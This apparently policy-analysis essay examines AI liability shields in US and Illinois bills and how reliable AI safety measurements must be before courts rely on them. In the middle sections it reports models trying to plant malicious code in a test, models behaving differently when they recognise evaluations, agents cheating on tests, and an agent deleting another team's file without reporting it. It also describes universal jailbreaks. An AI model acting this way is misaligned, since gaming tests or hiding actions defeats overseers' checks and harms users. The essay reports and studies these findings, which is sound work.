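SB 3444, an Illinois bill of February 2026, offered immunity for the largest harms. According to BillTrack50's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), the developer of a frontier model would not be liable for "critical harms" if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The developer could also meet the publication requirements by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making a suitable agreement with a federal agency.

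Critical harms meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*. They included attacks with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons made with AI's help. The developer had to summarise the results of its safety assessments in its report, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, but no particular result would have disqualified the developer.

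OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer, a member of its Global Affairs team, testified that AI needed federal regulation to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The company argued that the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

Anthropic announced in April that it opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Anthropic would have qualified for the same immunity, so it was giving up a legal advantage, though this also suited its reputation for caution. It supported another bill, SB 3261, which would have required published safety plans and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

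Two law professors criticised SB 3444 in the same article. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are usually liable whatever their state of mind. Under the bill, a developer that was merely negligent would owe nothing. Gabriel Weil called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get almost complete protection from claims over extreme events in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

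The threshold would have produced odd results. A negligent developer whose model helped someone kill 99 people could be liable for all the deaths, but could owe nothing if the same attack killed 100. Ball's weaker version, by contrast, gives the most protection for smaller incidents.

One can defend a limit on liability for disasters, since no company could pay for the worst of them. The Price-Anderson Act sets such a limit for nuclear operators and also requires them to pool money for victims, whereas SB 3444 contained no compensation fund.

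Senators announced a different bill, SB 315, on May 13. It passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 on May 21, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*. The next day, SB 3444 went back to the committee that assigns bills, its last recorded action.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315, although it contained no liability shield. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes OpenAI as calling the measure "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws". In a Daily Herald article, OpenAI specifically praised the bill's annual audits. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, presented the laws of Illinois, California and New York as steps towards a common national standard. OpenAI had also cited uniform rules as a reason for supporting SB 3444, so it still aimed to avoid 50 different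 sets of rules, even though it now backed a law without immunity.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The penalty for failing to do so is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so it gives injured people no new claims, but it does not take away their existing ones.

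Illinois therefore secured outside audits without giving developers immunity. This is some evidence that developers will accept independent checks without legal protection in return. But the audits test whether a company follows its own safety framework, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out. A company with a weak framework could pass. Developers might resist a demanding safety score much more strongly, and a shield might still help persuade them to accept one.

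### A federal bill that protects the verifiers

In March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress stop states from penalising developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. Ball wanted to protect developers from similar claims, but only if they earned a safety certificate, which the White House proposal did not require.

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill of July 2026, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would instead require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a federally licensed IVO. The IVO would report at least every six months on whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

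The bill gives developers no liability shield. For catastrophic risk, it would stop states from requiring developers to publish safety information, undergo audits or report incidents. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets. But the bill preserves state laws that apply generally and do not single out AI developers, which should include ordinary negligence and product liability. The bill does not specify how much weight a court should give to a favourable IVO report.

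The IVOs themselves would get very broad immunity. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by its wilful misconduct. The claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, and could not obtain the IVO's records until the IVO had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the law that protects makers of emergency vaccines. A small IVO could never pay for a billion-dollar disaster, so without some protection few organisations might apply for a licence. But an IVO that carelessly missed an obvious danger would owe the victims nothing, and only the government could hold it to account.

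The bill's test of acceptable risk is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a standard for results, but nobody can reliably measure either side. It could also be quite lenient. Suppose a model is likely to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model would seem to pass, even if a $10 million precaution could halve the risk. Negligence law would normally require the developer to take that precaution. Keeping liability alongside the federal standard, as Shavell's model supports, would therefore give the developer a reason to do more than the minimum.

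OpenAI endorsed the FRONTIER Act in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). As in Illinois, it supported mandatory outside review without a shield for developers.

### The push for more liability

Other proposals would make it easier to sue AI developers. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and create a federal claim for harm from defective designs or inadequate warnings. Three other proposals would also extend developers' liability: Hawley's later bill with Chris Murphy on hacking by AI agents, Representative Lori Trahan's draft and the Future of Life Institute's model bill.

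Weil, who has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune that the law should go in the opposite direction from SB 3444. The case for these bills is that developers know their models best, so a company that has to pay for the harm its models cause may find cheap precautions that no legislator or auditor has thought of.

Ball's best reply concerns models that anyone can download. Their developers cannot watch how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. A claimant could always argue that it would have been more careful to keep the model on the developer's own servers. Ball concludes that any liability for misuse would in practice become strict liability for these developers. Some might stop releasing such models, which would prevent some harm but also end many useful and harmless projects. Whether that would be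 better overall depends on how dangerous the models are, which neither side can settle with a legal argument.

The two camps' proposals are partly compatible. Trahan, for example, supports both compulsory verification and broader liability. If Congress passed one of the liability bills, developers would have more to gain from a voluntary shield and might be willing to meet a much higher safety standard to get it.

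## What must a safety measurement prove before a court relies on it?

A safety score needs much stronger support if it can end a lawsuit than if a jury weighs it with other evidence. Under an early version of California's SB 813, a certificate could have defeated the whole claim, but under the bill now, an audit of an AI system is one piece of evidence among others.

American courts already have rules for scientific evidence. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a morning-sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to keep unreliable science from the jury. It suggested they consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, how often it is wrong, and whether standards govern its use. Since 2023, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 has explicitly required the side offering an expert to show that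 the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's conditions, including sufficient data and reliable methods. Some states, including New York and Illinois, still use a rule from a 1923 case about an early lie detector, which requires that scientists in the field generally accept the method.

Admissibility rules determine only what the jury may hear. If an expert presents a safety score, the other side can cross-examine that expert and call its own, and the jury can disregard the score. If the score bars the claim, nobody gets that chance to correct a mistake, and the same error defeats every similar claim. A legislature can also make a score decisive without a judge reviewing its reliability, so the statute itself has to contain the safeguards.

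Courts can be careful with a number that decides a case. In drunk-driving law, a driver over the legal alcohol limit is guilty even if they drove well. In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court let readings from a new breath-testing machine prove that offence only after experts had examined the machine's source code, and it ordered corrections to the software.

An AI safety score should have to pass six tests. The levels of proof in this table reflect how much an injured person stands to lose if the score is wrong, though no statute sets them.

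| Test | Enough for a jury to hear the score | Needed before the score bars a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The score predicts real injuries | A plausible link that experts can dispute | Records showing that systems with better scores injure fewer people |
| Enough data exist to establish the rate | A stated margin of error | An upper limit on the rate of harm that is below the legal maximum |
| Another tester gets the same result | A method that others can repeat | Agreement between independent testers |
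| The developer cannot raise the score without raising safety | Disclosure of every attempt at the test | Fresh, secret test cases and checks against real use |
| The result still applies after the model changes | Expert evidence that the changes did not matter | A test of the version that caused the harm, or proof that it was equivalent |
| The measured harm is the harm in the lawsuit | Some relevance to the claim | A match in the kind of harm, the users and the conditions |

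### Does a better score mean fewer injuries?

Cars that do better in crash tests have also protected drivers better in real crashes. In 2011 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, compared its side-impact ratings with records of real crashes. When hit on the driver's side, drivers of cars with the best rating were 70 percent less likely to die than drivers of cars with the worst.

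Researchers have little comparable evidence for AI. Many are still asking whether a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, has what psychologists call construct validity, meaning that it measures the quality it is named after. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were ability itself. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Benchmarks of safe behaviour often tried to measure contested ideas such as "harmlessness", so two of them could measure different things under the same name. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed only moderately, so these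 percentages are approximate.

A test that only asks a model questions can be badly misleading. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in a real person's software project. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. Six of the seven models often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked directly, they answered that it would harm real people. All six would therefore have scored well on a written exam on recognising harm. The size of the gap between their answers and their behaviour depended partly on how the question was worded.

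Testing a model on real conversations seems to predict its behaviour after release better than testing it on difficult prompts. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had its successor write the next reply. They compared the rate of misbehaviour in those replies with the rate after release. When the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

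The forecasts of actual rates were weaker. One kind of cheating turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change. The study also counted misbehaviour, not injuries. The same rate of bad advice could cause very different amounts of harm, because a doctor may catch mistakes that a patient at home might miss.

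### How many harmless trials are enough?

Suppose a system has a probability *p* of causing harm in each independent trial. The chance of *n* harmless trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To set an upper limit on *p* with 95 percent confidence, a tester finds the value at which this chance is 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

By the statistical rule of three, 1,000 harmless answers in a row show only that the rate of harm is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. If people used the system a million times a day, it could still give up to about 3,000 harmful answers. Showing a rate below one in a million takes about 3 million answers, all harmless.

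In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied similar reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years. If one person died during the test, the distance would rise to about 435 million miles.

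Common harms are much easier to measure. Automotive Fleet gives a rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the same rule about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough. A legislature could therefore measure a frequent, minor harm in place of a rare, serious one, but somebody would first have to show that the two rise and fall together.

A test that requires a perfect record also fails many good products. If the limit is one harm in a million trials, a system that causes harm once in 3 million is three times as safe as required, yet it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 3 million trials without harm. To have a 95 percent chance, it would need a rate of about one in 60 million. Developers would weigh the risk of failing when deciding whether to pursue a shield. A longer test that allows a few failures separates safe systems from dangerous ones more reliably,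 but it costs more.

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If an automated grader misses half of them, the upper limit doubles to 6/*n*.

### When an attacker repeats what works

The 3/*n* rule fails if the trials are not independent. A tester who rewords 300 scenarios 10,000 times each has 3 million trials, but may have learned little more than they would from 300 independent ones. The upper limit would then be closer to 1 percent than to one in a million.

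Deliberate attacks are a harder problem, because a model's failure rate in ordinary use puts no upper limit on its failure rate under attack. Suppose one request in 10 million is worded so that a model explains how to make a poison. Three million randomly chosen requests would probably all get harmless answers. But an attacker who finds the wording that works can use it every time and post it online for others.

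In February 2026, UK AISI described an automated way to generate "universal jailbreaks" against even the best-defended systems. These are inputs that get past a model's safeguards on many different requests. For harm caused by misuse, a better measure might be how much time, skill and money testers need to find an attack that works. That would still be weak support for barring a claim, because the next team may find an attack more easily.

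### Would another tester get the same result?

Two careful testers can get different scores from the same model if they run it differently. ARC-AGI-3, one of the AI reasoning tests run by the organisation ARC Prize, is a set of unfamiliar games. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on it with ARC Prize's standard setup and 99.9 percent with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

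The difference comes from the software around the model. The standard setup let the model carry forward notes it chose to keep. The other also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. According to OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, ARC Prize keeps its standard setup simple to make comparisons fair and weaknesses easy to see, while commercial developers adapt their software to each model.

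ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the test setup, and each score is accurate for the setup that produced it. The benchmark measures ability, not safety, but a safety score could vary in the same way. If a liability shield required a score of 90 percent, a developer could qualify under one setup and not under another, so the law would have to specify the setup. The fairest choice is usually the setup that customers use. The law would also have to specify the computing limit, because UK AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an AI agent can use changes its measured capability. A test with a low limit could make a dangerous model look harmless.

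### Can the developer raise the score without raising safety?

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. One sign it used was that the wheels turned while the steering wheel stayed still. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions with portable equipment while driving, and American regulators made the fraud public in 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. A second laboratory following the official procedure would have got the same clean result, so agreement between testers does not rule out cheating.

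An AI developer can also inflate a score in less dramatic ways. A model may have seen the test questions during training, which is more likely when testers reuse old material. Bean and colleagues found that 38 percent of benchmarks did so. A developer can also submit new versions until one passes. A system whose true rate of harm is exactly at the limit has a 5 percent chance of passing the test described above. If the developer submits 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. Fresh questions and a public record of every attempt would make both methods harder.

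The closest parallel to Volkswagen is a model that recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models a cybersecurity task in 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise. Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 mentioned in only 2 percent of runs, in its written reasoning, that it might be in a test of its behaviour, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. AISI could not tell whether the newer models were safer or better at noticing the test. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

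A small experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, suggests that a model may behave better when it is told it is being measured. On a task that tempted models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs. When the instructions began with a line explaining that the task measured agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7 percent. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

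A model that recognises a test doesn't always score better on it. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and false descriptions of what the test measured moved the results in opposite directions. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may therefore get a score that understates its safety.

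Newer models do not always voice more suspicion than older ones. Forkast reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found such remarks in 16 percent of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop could be good news, or the newer model may put fewer of its suspicions into words.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to deceive regulators, but a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer intending or knowing it. In that case, the exceptions in Texas and Michigan for companies that withheld or misrepresented information might not help a claimant. A statute could instead end the protection whenever a system does much worse in real use than in its test, whatever the developer intended. Someone would have to sample real use to find out, as the West Virginia researchers did when they tested Volkswagen's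 cars on the road.

### Does the result survive an update?

Strigini (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the RAND calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. A developer that updates its model every month and has to show a rate below one in a million needs 3 million new trials a month unless it can prove that the old results still apply. It could instead run both versions on the same cases and study every difference, which takes less testing but can easily miss a new fault too rare to appear in the sample.

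People other than the developer can also change a model. In October 2026, UK AISI reported on protein-design models that anyone can download. Removing dangerous material from the training data worked as a safeguard, but it might not survive fine-tuning, which is extra training that a user can carry out. If the safeguard fails after fine-tuning, a good score for the original model would be little evidence about a modified copy.

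A model can also behave differently when its surroundings change. Williams and colleagues found that differences between the test environment and the real one, such as in how software tools responded, contributed most to their largest forecasting errors. Changes in what users asked would alone have thrown the forecasts off by a factor of about 2.5 at most. Connecting a tested model to a new tool might therefore matter more than selling it to new customers.

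A certificate should name the model version and the tools and safeguards that were in place during the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that, in the July test, AISI had switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general-release models. That is a sensible way to study the model itself, but the result does not directly measure the risk from a product with those safeguards on.

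### Is it the harm in the lawsuit?

*Daubert* also requires scientific evidence to fit the question in the case. In the Supreme Court's example, astronomy can help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark. But evidence that the moon was full does not help the jury decide whether someone behaved irrationally that night, unless there is proof that full moons are linked to irrational behavior. The Texas court applied much the same idea to a safety standard in the air-bag case.

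Even a score that measures the right kind of harm may not reflect the risk to the claimant. Suppose a system that reads scans misses 1 percent of tumours overall. If 5 percent of the patients with tumours are children and it misses 10 percent of their tumours, it misses only about 0.5 percent of the adults'. A shield that required an average miss rate of no more than 1 percent would use results almost entirely from adults to block a child's claim. Measuring children separately would solve this, but by the 3/*n* rule it would take about 300 scans of children with tumours, with no misses, to show a rate below 1 percent. For a rare childhood cancer, a hospital might need many years to collect that many.

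A low rate of harm is relevant to whether the design was reasonably safe, but much less relevant to a claim that the developer ignored a warning about a particular fault, or that a faulty update damaged the copy one hospital was using. A shield based on the score should not block those claims.

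## Which AI measurements could bear legal weight today?

Crash rates for driverless cars are the strongest candidate. They measure injuries on real roads directly, so nobody has to infer harm from a test score. Measurements of medical systems that do one task come next. Measurements of general-purpose models are much weaker, because hardly any come with evidence that a better score means fewer injuries.

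### Driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, compares its crashes with those of human drivers. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
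| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from federally required reports, regardless of fault. It takes human crash rates from police and traffic records for the same areas, excluding freeways, and weights them toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. People fail to report about a third of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. It doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

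The figure for serious crashes comes from very few events. Waymo had about 3, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even so, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval is less than a fifth of the human rate. A few misclassified crashes would matter more than this statistical uncertainty. Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries, and marks a crash as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time.

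Deaths are too rare for a comparison, and Waymo accepts that it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths alone. At the national rate used in Kalra and Paddock's RAND report, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered. Waymo's mileage is close to the 275 million miles in the report's calculation, but that figure assumed no deaths. People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars, including a January 2025 crash in San Francisco in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo.

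Researchers outside the company have reached a similar result for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes its study of federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Only 22 percent of 736 crashes met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The results varied by city, with 76 percent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35 percent fewer in San Francisco, and 4 percent more in Austin, where the sample was small.

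Waymo's cars also led to fewer insurance claims than human drivers did. In a study of about 25 million miles that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo, property damage claims were 88 percent lower and bodily injury claims were 92 percent lower. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent. Claims are closer than crashes to what a court decides, because a liability insurer normally pays only if its policyholder was responsible.

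All these studies depend on mileage that Waymo chose to disclose. Companies must report crashes but not miles, and IIHS notes that Waymo's competitors do not publish their mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the kinds of crashes human drivers have with those of every company that reports driverless crashes. That method does not require mileage, but it cannot show which company's cars crash least often. A liability shield for driverless cars would have to make disclosing mileage a condition of protection.

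It would also need to set a minimum distance driven in each city. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, which appears in its data as a 100 percent reduction. But it had driven only 8.6 million miles there, and human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over that distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15 percent chance of having none.

### What a good average missed

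Waymo's injury crash rate in Austin was 84 percent below that of human drivers. The city's school district documented 19 times that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus. Once, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update it said it had finished installing in mid-November. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the violations happened after that, and in November 2026 the federal road safety regulator began investigating whether the fix had worked.

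Both findings can be true, because children getting off school buses make up a tiny part of city traffic and a fault that endangers them hardly changes the average. Waymo's figures also pool many versions of its software, since dividing the miles among versions would leave too few to judge each one. A new fault could therefore exist for some time before it showed up in the crash rate.

For these reasons, I don't think a legislature should grant immunity. The evidence better supports a rebuttable presumption that the car's design was reasonably safe. This would help Waymo in an ordinary collision at a junction, where its record is best. A child hit beside a school bus could overturn the presumption by showing that Waymo knew of the fault and had not corrected it. The presumption should cover only cities and road types where Waymo has driven enough miles, which for now excludes freeways.

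### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* sets a driving standard without quantifying it. The Act requires the government to write safety principles under which self-driving vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer overall. Much of the system is not yet in place, and the UK Government's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* gave a target of having the detailed rules by the second half of 2027.

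The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Under these, a vehicle should, for example, obey traffic law, respond to hazards early and take particular care around children and cyclists. The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, local collision records are not always reliable, and collision figures arrive only after officials must decide whether to allow the vehicle on the road. Examiners can test behaviour before that decision, in simulation, on a track and in traffic.

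Careful and competent drivers are safer than average ones, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Waymo's comparison with average drivers therefore doesn't directly show whether its cars meet the British standard. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate properly. But even if careful drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 percent lower than theirs.

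Courts would find the standard familiar, since it resembles the reasonable person of negligence law. But an official who judges that a vehicle drove well in tests is predicting how it will behave, and at first that judgment should count only as evidence. The Act also requires the government to report every year on how self-driving vehicles perform. If several years of those reports confirmed the prediction, a presumption would be easier to justify.

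### Medical AI with one task

Researchers can often count the errors of a medical system with a single task, because there is a right answer to compare its output with. One such system, IDx-DR, looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and gives a result without a doctor interpreting the image. In *Pivotal Trial of an Autonomous AI-Based Diagnostic System* (2018), Abràmoff and colleagues tested it on 900 patients at ordinary clinics. They set targets in advance of detecting at least 85 percent of patients with the disease and clearing at least 82.5 percent of those without it. The system detected 87.2 percent and cleared 90.7 percent, and the FDA allowed it onto the market in 2018.

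This was very nearly the kind of performance condition a shield would need, but the 95 percent confidence interval for detection ran from about 82 to 91 percent, so the true rate could have been below the target. If passing the trial were to bar a patient's claim, the lower end of the interval should have to clear the target, which would take a larger trial. The maker accepted responsibility for the system's diagnostic errors and bought malpractice insurance without waiting for a shield.

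Trials can also measure harm more directly. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI, and its final results appeared in *The Lancet* in 2026. Between screenings, doctors found 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group screened without AI. Chance could explain the difference, but the trial gave good evidence that screening with AI was not meaningfully worse. Radiologists still read the scans, so the result would be poor support for shielding the developer if a hospital used the software alone.

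An AI system can perform much worse outside its developer's own tests. Many American hospitals used a system from the records company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the system on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. It missed 67 percent of the patients who had sepsis, while raising alerts for 18 percent of all patients. Epic's own figures had suggested it was much more accurate.

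The developer of a single-task diagnostic system could receive a rebuttable presumption against claims over missed or mistaken diagnoses if the system had met a preset target in a trial and the hospital's own results had stayed close to the trial's. Hospitals would have to follow up patients the system had cleared, because they would otherwise learn of few missed cases. A new version would need a new comparison. Without local results, the trial should count as evidence but not create the presumption.

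### Harmful requests

General-purpose models have no single task, so testers pick one kind of failure at a time. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan tested 54 models with attacks meant to make them help with chemical or biological weapons. It keeps the test questions private so that developers cannot train on them, which is a strength. The published score is the chance that one attempt gets past the safeguards. In the chemical test, this was 1.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

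An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1.4 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts. At 5.7 percent, that would take only 12 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, so the true numbers could be higher or lower, but a low score for one attempt doesn't mean that a determined person will fail. The score also doesn't measure whether the answer would have helped anyone build a weapon. It is useful evidence that a developer put effort into its safeguards, but it is too weak to shift the burden of proof.

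### False answers

The testing firm Artificial Analysis gives AI models difficult factual questions. It records how often a model guesses, instead of declining to answer, on the questions it doesn't get right. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), the firm reported a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. A month earlier, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, it reported 50 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

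The firm calls this the "hallucination rate", but it differs from the share of all questions that get a false answer. Suppose one model knows 90 percent of the answers and guesses wrong on half of the rest, so it gives a false answer to 5 percent of all questions. Another knows 40 percent and guesses wrong on 11 percent of the rest, so it gives a false answer to 6.6 percent. The second model has a much lower hallucination rate, 11 percent against 50, but misleads people more often. A statute that set a maximum rate would have to specify which of the two measures it used.

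Neither number would predict injuries very well, because a wrong date in a history essay harms nobody, while a wrong drug dose can kill. A score for false answers could be relevant evidence if a claimant relied on a similar factual answer. In a medical case, the developer would need a separate test of medical questions before the score could support anything stronger.

### Cheating by agents

Gray Swan also measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. This test comes closer than most AI tests to the harm a lawsuit might involve, because a customer could lose data this way.

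The results, published in December 2026, cover 20 models and 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, but the one between the best two could easily change with different scenarios. Gray Swan ran each variant five times, but little can be learned about how a model behaves in new situations by repeating the same scenario. Even a model that never cheated in 25 independent scenarios might cheat in up to about 11 percent of new ones, at 95 percent confidence.

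OpenAI came first in Gray Swan's tests but did worse than Anthropic in tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all the institute's capability evaluations. For example, models searched online for answers or attacked systems outside the exercise. 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study, gives the rates for five models in cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, attempting to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1 percent), and Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest, at 7.8 percent. All three OpenAI models cheated more often than both of Anthropic's. The two organisations tested different versions on different tasks, so both results could be right, but a developer could choose whichever test suited it.

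These scores may be more useful against a developer than for it. A company that sold an agent for unsupervised work, knowing the agent had cheated in more than half of its test runs, would struggle to argue that it had been careful. A rate of 0.8 percent doesn't show that a company was careful, because a customer who runs 1,000 tasks a day could still see eight cases of cheating a day.

### Dangerous capabilities

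Some tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it or people lost control of it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and self-improvement. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) covers hacking, manipulation, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

A low score on a thorough test can be reassuring, since a model that cannot design a pathogen will not help anyone make one. But testers may not have brought out everything the model can do, and better tools can later add to its abilities. Cheating can inflate a score, because a model that looks up the answer appears more capable than it is, so AISI's staff check the records of test runs by hand.

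A high score on a dangerous-capability test does not show that the developer was careless, because the ability that lets a model find software flaws for an attacker also lets it find them for the software's owner. If a shield depended on low capability, it would reward developers for selling less useful models, and the most capable models, where safety matters most, would never qualify. These tests are more useful for deciding which models need strong safeguards, and in court they could serve as evidence of what the developer knew.

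### Incidents per unit of use

The ideal measure would be the harm a model causes in real use, divided by how much people use it. Driverless cars come close because crashes are visible and miles are easy to count, but the incidents and the miles still have to cover the same driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides incidents from a public database by 23.4 million miles of autonomous driving and gets 1.67 incidents per million miles. But the incidents came from several places and included near misses and software faults, while the miles were all in California. The result also can't be compared directly with the human rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles because, as the study cautions, the two numbers count different things.

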